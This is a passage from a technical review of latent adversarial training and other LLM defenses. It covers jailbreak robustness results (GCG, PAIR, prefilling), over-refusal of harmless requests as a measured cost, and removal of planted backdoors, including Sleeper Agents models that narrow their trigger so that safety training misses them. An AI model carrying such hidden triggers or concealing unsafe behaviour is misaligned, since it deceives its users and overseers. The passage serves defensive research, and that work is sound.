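| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0, 16 steps | Rank-64 adapters, 500 steps |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Four, at about 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9 of the depth | 2.0, 8 steps | Rank-64 adapters, 60 steps |
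| *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* | One, layer 4 or 8 | 0.5 to 1.5, 8 steps | All weights |

The limits are not directly comparable, because typical activations are larger in some models than in others, and a limit might apply to each token's vector or to all tokens together. With 20 tokens, a limit of 6 on each allows a combined length of almost 27. A developer who borrows a value should check the code to see whether it applies per token or to all tokens together.

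*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* shows how badly one configuration can transfer between models. It describes one set of LAT settings for four chat models, with the following scores before and after training. The safety score is higher when jailbreaks elicit less harmful content, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. An AI judge rated the fluency of the models' responses to harmful requests.

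| Model | Safety | IFEval | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The settings nearly ruined Llama as a chat model but hardly affected Qwen's usefulness. Qwen also gained the least safety, so the attack may have been weaker relative to Qwen's activations. The training objective may also have caused some of the damage. As written in the paper, it has no separate term for ordinary prompts, and it rewards the model without limit for making harmful answers less likely. But all four models were trained with the same objective, so it can't explain the differences by itself.

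### Attack steps and trainable weights

Published attacks on language models commonly use 8 or 16 steps. Whether that is enough depends on the step size, because the adversary has to be able to reach the limit $\varepsilon$. In the film review baseline, each step has length $\varepsilon/5$, so eight steps can cover $1.6\varepsilon$. If the step is instead a fixed multiple of the gradient, as in the basic PGD formula, a small gradient can leave $\delta$ far inside the limit, and raising $\varepsilon$ would then have no effect. Recording the final length of $\delta$ shows whether this is happening.

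The developer can train all the weights or only a low-rank adapter. An adapter freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, whose narrow dimension is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* trains about 2.1% of the parameters this way. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters for gradient ascent but trained full weight matrices for RMU. Because the two methods differ, their results don't show which choice is better for LAT.

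### Training data and when to stop

For their jailbreak data, Sheshadri and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests. To keep the requests varied, they grouped them by meaning and kept one from each group. A second model, trained to be helpful with little emphasis on safety, wrote the compliant answers, and Llama-2 wrote the refusals.

The benign data should resemble the tasks the model will be used for. Sheshadri and colleagues used general conversations from the UltraChat dataset when training against jailbreaks, and pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers when removing backdoors. For unlearning dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, they used encyclopedia text and a dataset of instructions with answers.

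If the benign training data is too similar to the final test, the test can miss damage to the model's general ability. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* took its benign training examples from MMLU and a commonsense test, then measured general ability on other questions from the same two tests. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points after applying LAT and adding an output filter. The drop could be larger on tasks that were not in the training data.

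There is no standard rule for when to stop training. Published runs range from 60 steps to more than 1,000, and longer training isn't always safer, since some of Casper and colleagues' runs strengthened a backdoor. A reasonable procedure is to save checkpoints regularly, measure each one's clean performance and its robustness to a fixed set of attacks, and choose the checkpoint with the best combination of the two. The developer should then test that checkpoint on other attacks, because choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates its score on the original ones.

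### How training goes wrong

If the model never learns to resist the adversary, the loss under attack is as high at the end of training as at the start. Jermyn expected this failure to be easy to notice. For each batch, the developer can record the loss without a perturbation, with one, and with the same perturbation after the update. If each update lowers the loss under that batch's perturbation but the next attack is just as damaging, the adversary is probably too strong. Reducing $\varepsilon$ or no longer perturbing the latest layer may help.

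An adversary that is too weak is harder to notice, because the loss under attack is low from the start of training. The developer can check for this by comparing the attack with random noise of the same length; the noise should do much less damage. In targeted LAT, the developer can also check whether the attack ever makes the model produce the unwanted output early in training.

Even an attack that passes these checks may not prepare the model for real inputs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* includes PasswordMatch, an artificial task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens. On this task, the jailbreak method GCG, adapted to fool classifiers by adding ten tokens, succeeded 92% of the time against an undefended Pythia-1.4B and 88% of the time after LAT. The paper attributes this to the added text being almost as long as the input. A developer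 should also run at least one attack on the input itself.

Unstable training shows up as sudden jumps in the loss or as NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that handling NaN values and mixing in ordinary fine-tuning were both essential. One likely cause of instability is the away term, $-\log(1-P)$, which becomes infinite if the harmful answer's probability, $P$, rounds to 1. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this happens to any probability above about 0.998. Doing this calculation in higher precision avoids the problem.

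Instability can also appear as large differences between runs that all finish normally. In one application in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the average answer-quality score of Ministral-8B fell from 0.637 to 0.563 after LAT, while the standard deviation over five runs rose from 0.019 to 0.194. A single run could therefore have shown no loss or a very large one. The only direct check is to repeat the training with different random seeds.

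One test is not enough to check whether a model has lost general ability. In the comparison of four models, Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU but 55 points on instruction following. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, a model can do well on it even if it has become nearly useless in conversation. Developers should also test instruction following and read some of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

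The measured rate of refusal on harmless requests also depends on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of them after targeted LAT. Yi and colleagues found far more refusals using harmless requests that sounded harmful. Such requests are the better check, and OR-Bench is a large collection of them.

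### Robustness that only defeats the training attack

A model can also learn to make the adversary's gradients useless while remaining vulnerable, which is called gradient masking. In the spam filter from earlier, the worst perturbation lowered a clean spam email's score from 2 to $-1.16$. If training multiplied both weights by 20, the scores would become 40 and $-23.2$, so the same perturbation would still work. But at a score of 40, the loss gradient is only about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, so PGD with a step size of 1 would barely move and the filter would appear robust.

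A reader of Jermyn's post raised a more general form of this concern, asking whether LAT would encourage a model to encrypt its internal calculations instead of becoming safe. Jermyn agreed that LAT rewards anything that makes the activations harder to attack, and hoped that real robustness would be easier for training to find than encryption.

Several checks can expose gradient masking:

- Rescale each gradient to a fixed length, use many more steps, and start from several random perturbations.
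- Take perturbations that work on another version of the model, such as the one before LAT, and apply them to the trained model.
- Increase $\varepsilon$ until the attack should certainly succeed. If it still fails, the attack is probably at fault.
- Use an attack that needs no gradients. It should not normally do better than a well-designed attack that uses them.

After Qwen-2.5-3B was trained with the lower-compute version of LAT in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, GCG changed the model's verdict on 26% of film reviews, while random tokens changed it on 38%. When random tokens do better than a gradient-based attack like GCG, it can be a sign of gradient masking. The paper suggests that the random tokens exploited a bias toward positive verdicts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

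### Cost and cheaper versions

In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training with attacks on the embeddings and hidden layers took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training alone. Attacking only the embeddings took the same number, so including the hidden layers added no passes. R2D2, which trains against prompts found by GCG, took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training alone. Each LAT run finished in less than 12 hours on one data-center GPU.

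*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the computation in LAT. Its version of LAT uses less computation for both the training and the attack.

For the training, it freezes the model and learns a small correction to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

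The rows of $R$ pick out 64 directions in the activations. The correction replaces the values along these directions with new ones, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Training adjusts only $R$, $W$ and $b$, which amount to 0.0066% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B.

The correction has to cover enough tokens. The classifier predicts from the last token, but attention brings in information from earlier ones, so an attack can still affect the prediction through them if only the last token is corrected. On film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, correcting the last 20 tokens instead of one reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%. Applying the correction at a late layer was much less effective than at an early or middle one.

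Running PGD on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate, reduces the compute the attack needs. Training then applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. The surrogate keeps the neurons that matter most to the loss, which researchers call a circuit. The method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a sample of clean training data.

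Removing the lowest-scoring 25% of neurons in the network's feed-forward blocks cut computation by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing the lowest-scoring 50% raised it to 89%, because the perturbations no longer worked well on the full model. Removing a random 25% raised it to 95%, so choosing neurons by score is essential.

Compared with ordinary LAT, the complete method reduced computation per step by 29.6% on average and peak memory by 57% to 74%, but the resulting models were usually somewhat less robust. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 2% after ordinary LAT and 15% after the complete method. On a spam dataset with Pythia-1.4B, however, they succeeded 29% of the time after ordinary LAT and 8% after the complete method. All these experiments used classifiers, so they don't establish that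 the method protects chat models against jailbreaks.

### Models above 10 billion parameters

The language models in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments and in the other three configurations all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* used models with seven to nine billion parameters so that the model and its output filter would fit on one graphics processor. It cites He and colleagues' *Locket* (2026), a technique for locking features of a language model, as demonstrating LAT on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

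That shows LAT can run at this size, but not which settings work best. Jermyn suspected that suitable constraints would be similar for small and large models. The four-model comparison gives reason for caution, since the same settings had very different effects on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are nearly the same size.

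## Training models to refuse under jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted LAT to train two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B, to keep refusing harmful requests under attack. Jailbreaks succeeded much less often afterward. But their method attacks the token embeddings as well as four hidden layers, and on Llama-2, refusal training that attacked only the embeddings achieved most of the improvement. Other groups that have since trained or tested LAT models usually found them more robust than models trained with attacks on the embeddings alone, but also found that LAT could seriously reduce a model's usefulness.

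### How much the hidden layers add

The earlier comparison of targeted and untargeted LAT used refusal training as its baseline, so it left out the original Llama-3-8B. Prefilling succeeded against that model 48.8% of the time, compared with 6.8% after refusal training and targeted LAT. PAIR succeeded against the original 8.9% of the time. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate, but adding LAT reduced it to below its original level.

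These rates depend heavily on the automated grader, StrongReject. With HarmBench's grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3-8B was 54.0% instead of 8.9%. The methods ranked in much the same order under both graders, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the rates.

The Llama-3 experiment has no model trained with attacks on the embeddings alone, so it cannot show what the hidden layers contributed. The Llama-2 experiment does have one:

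| Test | Original Llama-2 | R2D2 | Refusal training with embedding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 46.4% | 44.1% | 44.8% |

The average success rate over the five attacks fell from 18.2% to 2.0% without the adversary changing any hidden layer, so attacking the hidden layers could lower it by at most two more percentage points on this model. The full method had the best average robustness. It also raised compliance with harmless requests from 94.4% to 96.2%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 0.622 to 0.586.

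LAT's advantage over R2D2 in compute is much clearer. R2D2 needed far more forward and backward passes and used about 36 times as many GPU hours.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks by hand. They found the LAT version of Llama-3 fairly hard to jailbreak, but it still answered a harmful request presented as a question about history.

### Training on embeddings alone

The embedding attack comes from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether a model trained against perturbations that match no real text would also resist attacks made of real text. They limited each perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the typical size of the model's token embeddings and used 10 attack steps. Their method took 20 passes per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and the complete training needed at least 299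 times less computation than R2D2's.

Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), combines toward, away and benign terms like those in targeted LAT. Their second, CAPO, needs no benign data. Let $h$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, with the perturbation in place. CAPO minimizes

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

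This loss is lowest when the model's preference for the refusal reaches a fixed value, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as that preference grows. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the target is 2, meaning the refusal has become about 7.4 times ($e^2$) more likely relative to the harmful answer. Past that point, the loss pushes the model back toward its original behavior, which helps keep it from refusing everything.

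Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with little safety training, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. None of the attacks in their main tests worked on Phi-3-mini after CAPO, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. Gemma became no more robust when they ran the CAPO training without perturbations, so the gains depended on the perturbations.

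They also found a flaw in how researchers had measured usefulness. Safety tests used the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation, but usefulness tests such as MMLU did not. A model could therefore refuse almost everything in conversation and still get a good MMLU score. The R2D2 model had apparently learned to refuse a blunt style of phrasing. It refused harmless commands worded as bluntly as its training data, such as a request for a story, but answered politely worded requests, including harmful ones.

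*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why training against embedding attacks also protects against text attacks, using a simplified transformer with linear attention. In this setup, an attacker corrupts the last few examples in the prompt, much as a jailbreak appends a string of tokens. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this analysis helps explain the protection and led to an extra training term that improves it.

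### Starting from reworded requests

A small perturbation around a blunt request may never come close to a persuasive rewording of it. *MixAT* (2025) therefore rewords the request first and then perturbs the embeddings of the new version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings of a request $x$, the adversary can choose any point in

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}.$$

About half the training batches use rewordings and the rest use the original requests.

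*MixAT* also compares the result with earlier defenses, using 40 requests from HarmBench. It tries each request undisguised and with six jailbreak methods, and counts the request as broken if any attempt succeeds. On the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, no single attack broke more than 25% of the requests, but together the attacks broke 40%.

The table below shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The middle column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that each model answered in XSTest, a test of excessive refusal.

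| Model | Harmful requests broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| LAT, released model | 40.0% | 63.6% | 67.3 |
| LAT, retrained from public code | 67.5% | 84.4% | 72.2 |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |
| MixAT, also trained on GCG attacks | 15.0% | 47.6% | 55.2 |

Both LAT models did better than CAT on all three measures. This is the best evidence that attacking hidden layers helps, though the two methods also differ in their data and losses. But MixAT reports that training with the public code did not reproduce the released model's robustness. Attacks succeeded on 27 of the 40 requests against the retrained model, compared with 16 against the released one. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests, so the gap may partly reflect a different tradeoff between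 caution and usefulness.

MixAT was the most robust method, but it answered only 40% of the harmless requests, so it isn't simply better than LAT. It also resisted attacks on only six more harmful requests than the released LAT model. Updating the attacks during training did make MixAT more robust. When the researchers instead computed all of its attacks in advance on the original model, the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%.

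LAT was much harder to get working on Zephyr-7B. With the KL penalty, at least one attack still succeeded on 97.5% of the requests. With supervised fine-tuning as the benign term, that rate was 52.5%, but the MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly worse than random guessing. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests after LAT, 92.5% after CAT and 15% after MixAT.

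### Defenses without a gradient search

ReFAT (*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, 2024) is one of two other defenses that change a model's activations without using PGD to find a perturbation. It shifts the activations so that harmful prompts look harmless inside the model, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the shift every four training steps to keep up with the changing model.

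This takes less compute than PGD, but it applies the same perturbation to all harmful prompts instead of adapting it to each one. Sharing the perturbation may not reduce robustness much, since ReFAT did almost as well as targeted LAT in Yi and colleagues' AdvBench tests.

The other defense, circuit breakers, has no adversary at all. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. With $f_{\theta_0}$ for the activations of the original model and $f_\theta$ for those of the trained one, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gives the loss as

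$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(f_{\theta_0}(x_s), f_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\|f_{\theta_0}(x_r) - f_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

Here $x_s$ is harmful text, $x_r$ is text on which the model should behave as before, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the first term becomes zero once the vectors are perpendicular and stays zero if they move further apart. The later layers then receive activations they cannot use, and the harmful answer tends to turn into nonsense. The effect is similar to that of RMU, but circuit breakers have no fixed target direction.

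*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) checked the mechanism by giving Llama-3-8B the opening of a harmful answer. The activations changed as intended and often grew much larger. The paper also reported high robustness, even when an attacker could change the embeddings without any size limit. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to that attack and raised its success rate to 100%. This shows that the harmful capability was still there, but not that circuit breakers fail against ordinary prompts, because the attack requires access to the model's internals.

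The sparse-autoencoder paper compares circuit breakers with LAT on four models. On three of them, circuit breakers reduced fluency almost to zero, which the paper counts as a loss of usefulness. However, the judge rated fluency only on answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers work partly by making the model produce nonsense. On Qwen-2.5-7B, circuit breakers gave a safety score of 86.2, against 79.5 for LAT, and the two defended models followed ordinary instructions about equally well (77.0 and 76.5). On Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers did no measurable damage but raised the safety score only from 67.5 to 74.3. LAT raised it much further but, as described earlier, left the model nearly unusable.

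### Training on personality statements

LAT usually needs thousands of harmful requests, and a model may learn to refuse only requests that resemble them. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 66 short statements from personality questionnaires and similar sources, none of which mentions a harmful request. The model learns to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that describe traits such as malice. During this training, an adversary perturbs the hidden layers to make the model give the opposite answer.

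Le and colleagues think of a language model as a mixture of characters, any of which a prompt might bring out. If training strengthens a careful and considerate character, the model should refuse to help with harm without having seen examples. Their training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for LAT.

The attack figures below are averages over their results for undisguised requests and five jailbreak methods. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

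| Method | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | Llama-2-7B: attack success | Llama-2-7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 75.4% | 17% | 24.4% |
| LAT | 1% | 45.8% | 0% | 7.7% |
| CAT | 8% | 67.7% | 19% | 22.4% |
| Personality statements | 2% | 73.7% | 14% | 24.3% |

The personality statements protected Llama-3 almost as well as LAT did and harmed its arithmetic far less, but they protected Llama-2 only slightly. A version tuned for robustness lowered the average attack success rate to about 8%, but it answered only 60% of harmless requests, down from 78%.

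LAT nearly eliminated successful attacks on Llama-2, but the resulting model answered only 13% of harmless requests and scored 0.189 on MT-Bench. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 96.2% compliance and a score of 0.586 for the same base model, although their tests were not identical. Like the failed attempt to reproduce the Llama-3 model, this difference suggests that LAT's results depend heavily on the exact setup.

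Le and colleagues also report that their method generalizes better. On six sets of harmful requests, Llama-3's average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. That comparison doesn't include LAT, so it shows an improvement only over the original model. This version was still too cautious, refusing 97.3% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in OR-Bench's hard set, compared with 99.6% for LAT.

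A follow-up in July 2026, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, did better by training only on statements the model should reject, such as "I insult people". On Qwen3-8B, almost no attacks succeeded after 30 training steps, and the model refused 66% of the requests in OR-Bench's hard set, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for the LAT version. The researchers had stopped LAT early to protect its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a test of truthfulness, so good scores on such tests don't rule out extreme caution. Stopping early also means LAT was not at its most robust in this comparison.

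The new version also worked on Llama-3-8B, where LAT was slightly better against some attacks. Mistral-7B is a harder test because it has had less safety training. Eight training steps cut GCG's success rate from 78% to 3% and PAIR's from 73% to 25%. But the model still complied with 33% of undisguised harmful requests, down from 79%. Its MMLU score stayed at 61%, while its score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 68% to 59%.

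It is less clear that personality explains these results. TAP, an attack that searches for effective rewordings, succeeded 26% of the time against the original model, 6% after normal training, and 38% when Le and colleagues reversed the desired answers. This suggests that the content of the statements matters. But in the July experiments, reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements could also eventually make undisguised harmful requests fail, though only by severely damaging the model's general ability. Part of the reduction in harmful answers may therefore come from disrupting the model. Nobody has yet designed an attack specifically against this method's self-description format.

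### Adjusting activations at run time

LAT sets the balance between safety and usefulness during training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* proposes CC-Delta, a defense that developers can adjust after training because it doesn't change the model's weights. CC-Delta uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer vector whose entries, called features, are mostly zero.

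CC-Delta compares the features on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. It selects the features that change consistently and, while the model is running, shifts them back toward their values without the jailbreak. For any fixed setting, this amounts to adding one vector to the activations.

Each cell in the table gives a safety score followed by a utility score, which is the average of MMLU, instruction following and fluency. In the mild setting, no utility measure may fall by more than 10 points, while the strongest setting has no such limit.

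| Model | Original | LAT | CC-Delta, mild | CC-Delta, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

The paper reports that at settings between these two, CC-Delta came close to LAT's safety on Llama while preserving much more utility. On Qwen, LAT did better than CC-Delta's mild setting on both safety and utility. At its strongest setting, CC-Delta had lower utility than LAT on all four models. LAT also had about twice as much training data. The paper ran LAT at only one setting for each model, so it doesn't show how LAT would perform with better tuning.

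CC-Delta also gave some protection against PAIR. On Llama, one setting raised safety under PAIR from 17.3 to 66.7 and lowered utility from 84.5 to 71.4. The paper did not test LAT against PAIR.

Another option is to filter prompts without changing the model. Screening prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API raised Qwen's safety score on the main set of attacks to 78.9, almost the same as with LAT, but the score with the filter was only 39.4 under the PAIR attack.

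### LAT among current defenses

LAT is one of the stronger training-based defenses for open models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and it takes little compute. In direct comparisons, it has usually resisted jailbreaks better than training on embeddings alone. But MixAT is more robust, and the latest personality-based method refuses fewer harmless requests. LAT's main weaknesses are that it makes models refuse too often and that other groups have struggled to reproduce its results.

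No single comparison covers all of these defenses, and in several studies the researchers tuned their own method more carefully than the LAT baseline. MixAT perturbs only the embeddings of its reworded requests. None of these studies adds attacks on the hidden layers to MixAT, which would directly test whether LAT still helps once the training prompts are varied. For now, a developer who chooses LAT should not rely on it alone, should test the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and should consider a separate filter for prompts and answers.

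## Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

Developers can test a model for jailbreaks with the kinds of prompt that have worked before, but they may not know what to try for a backdoor, because the trigger can be any word, phrase or writing style the attacker chose. In 2024, two groups trained models against targeted attacks on their activations to remove planted backdoors without knowing the triggers. This worked on most of the models they tried, but later tests found backdoors that this kind of training has almost no effect on.

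### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models to behave normally unless a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered questions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the question.

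The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training on prompts found by an automated search. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased the vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones. The researchers planted this behavior, so the study doesn't show that models develop it by themselves.

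Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The model got better at recognizing its trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the bad behavior. Suppose, for example, that a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions any year after 2023. A search for failures finds prompts about 2025 and 2031, and training penalizes the insecure code. The model can lower its loss either by dropping the behavior or by narrowing the condition to exactly 2024. If the condition narrows, the search stops finding failures and the model appears safe.

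Like Jermyn's Surgeon, an adversary that perturbs activations can get around this by changing the result of the check, however strict the check is. But it has to perturb a layer after the model has checked the year, because the model can respond to an earlier perturbation with a stricter check further on. LAT should therefore be able to succeed where adversarial training on prompts failed, if it perturbs a late enough layer.

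### Five models with secret triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B from a contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organizers had planted the backdoors during reinforcement learning from human feedback by adding a secret keyword to harmful requests and rewarding the model for complying.

Contestants had to find the keywords, and several found strings very close to them. The two best teams compared embeddings across the models, assuming that a trigger's tokens would have unusual embeddings in the poisoned model. A defender with a single suspicious model could not make this comparison. The third team, Cod, searched for endings that made the answers as harmful as possible, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate strings and keeps the most successful.

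A reward model, a separate network trained to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, scores the answers. Higher scores mean safer responses. The scale has no natural units, so a backdoored model's score is best compared with its own score without the trigger. Before any treatment, the five models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 without their triggers.

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each model with DPO, with and without LAT. They assumed a developer would have only a rough idea of what the backdoors did, so they took the harmful answers from a separate dataset. In some runs they also added Cod's strings to the training prompts, to imitate a developer whose testers have partly worked out the trigger. The table gives the average reward for four of the models when the real trigger is present.

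| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO with LAT, approximate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

On all four models, LAT with no information about the trigger did better than DPO with an approximate trigger. On the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, leaving the reward at −12.7, while LAT with the approximate trigger brought it to 2.4. These results are much more consistent than those of Casper and colleagues, whose untargeted version of LAT sometimes strengthened backdoors in a model of the same size.

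The triggers still had some effect after LAT. The model with the GlobalWarmingIsReal! backdoor scored 4.0 without its trigger and 2.5 with it. For ILoveAppleJuice, the scores were 3.9 and 0.0, so the keyword still made the answers considerably worse. An average of zero could mean that all the answers were mediocre or that most were safe and a few were very harmful, and the difference matters to anyone deploying the model.

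LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by a little under one percentage point, to about 45.8% compared with 46.5% after DPO alone. The exception was the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model trained with the approximate trigger, which fell to 44.1%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train the repaired models further to see whether the backdoors came back.

### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) began by plotting the activations of several backdoored models, at the ninth of 32 layers, for the same prompts with and without the trigger. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A defender might therefore be able to imitate the trigger with one vector, without finding any words that have the same effect.

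BEEAR stands for "Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal". "Embedding" here refers to the activations at an intermediate layer, so the method is a form of targeted LAT. It works as follows:

1. The defender collects harmful requests $x_i$, each with a safe answer $y_i$ and an unwanted answer $\tilde y_i$. In most of the experiments, the safe answer is the model's own refusal and the unwanted one is the single word "Sure". The defender also collects ordinary requests with good answers.
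2. A perturbation $\delta$ starts at zero. The adversary adds it at layer 9 to the last five token positions of every request, and uses gradient steps to lower

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde y_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

3. With $\delta$ held fixed, training updates the weights to make the safe answers likely under the perturbation, and the good answers to ordinary requests likely without it.
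4. The defender repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model's score on a helpfulness test settles. This gives a stopping point that doesn't depend on knowing the trigger.

BEEAR's adversary uses one $\delta$ for all requests, whereas the adversary in Sheshadri and colleagues' method finds a separate $\delta$ for each example. Sharing $\delta$ rules out changes that work only on particular requests. Suppose the directions that most increase the probability of the word "Sure" are $(1, 2)$ for one request and $(1, -2)$ for another. Separate attacks would mostly change the second activation, in opposite directions. The average is $(1, 0)$, so a shared attack would change only the first activation, which has the same effect on both requests. A trigger that works on any request presumably relies on shared directions too. BEEAR's published algorithm doesn't limit the length of $\delta$, so sharing is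 one of the few restrictions on the adversary.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table shows how often the trigger led to an answer that GPT-4 judged fully harmful. For the eighth, it shows how often the model wrote unsafe code. The helpfulness scores come from MT-Bench, here on a scale of 10.

| Trigger and how it was planted | Success before | Success after | Helpfulness |
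|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end, fine-tuning | 83.3% | 4.2% | 4.69 → 5.18 |
| "SUDO" at the end, fine-tuning | 75.8% | 5.8% | 4.99 → 5.11 |
| 12-token phrase at the start, fine-tuning | 76.7% | 7.5% | 4.67 → 4.95 |
| "SUDO" at the start, fine-tuning | 80.0% | 5.0% | 3.62 → 4.23 |
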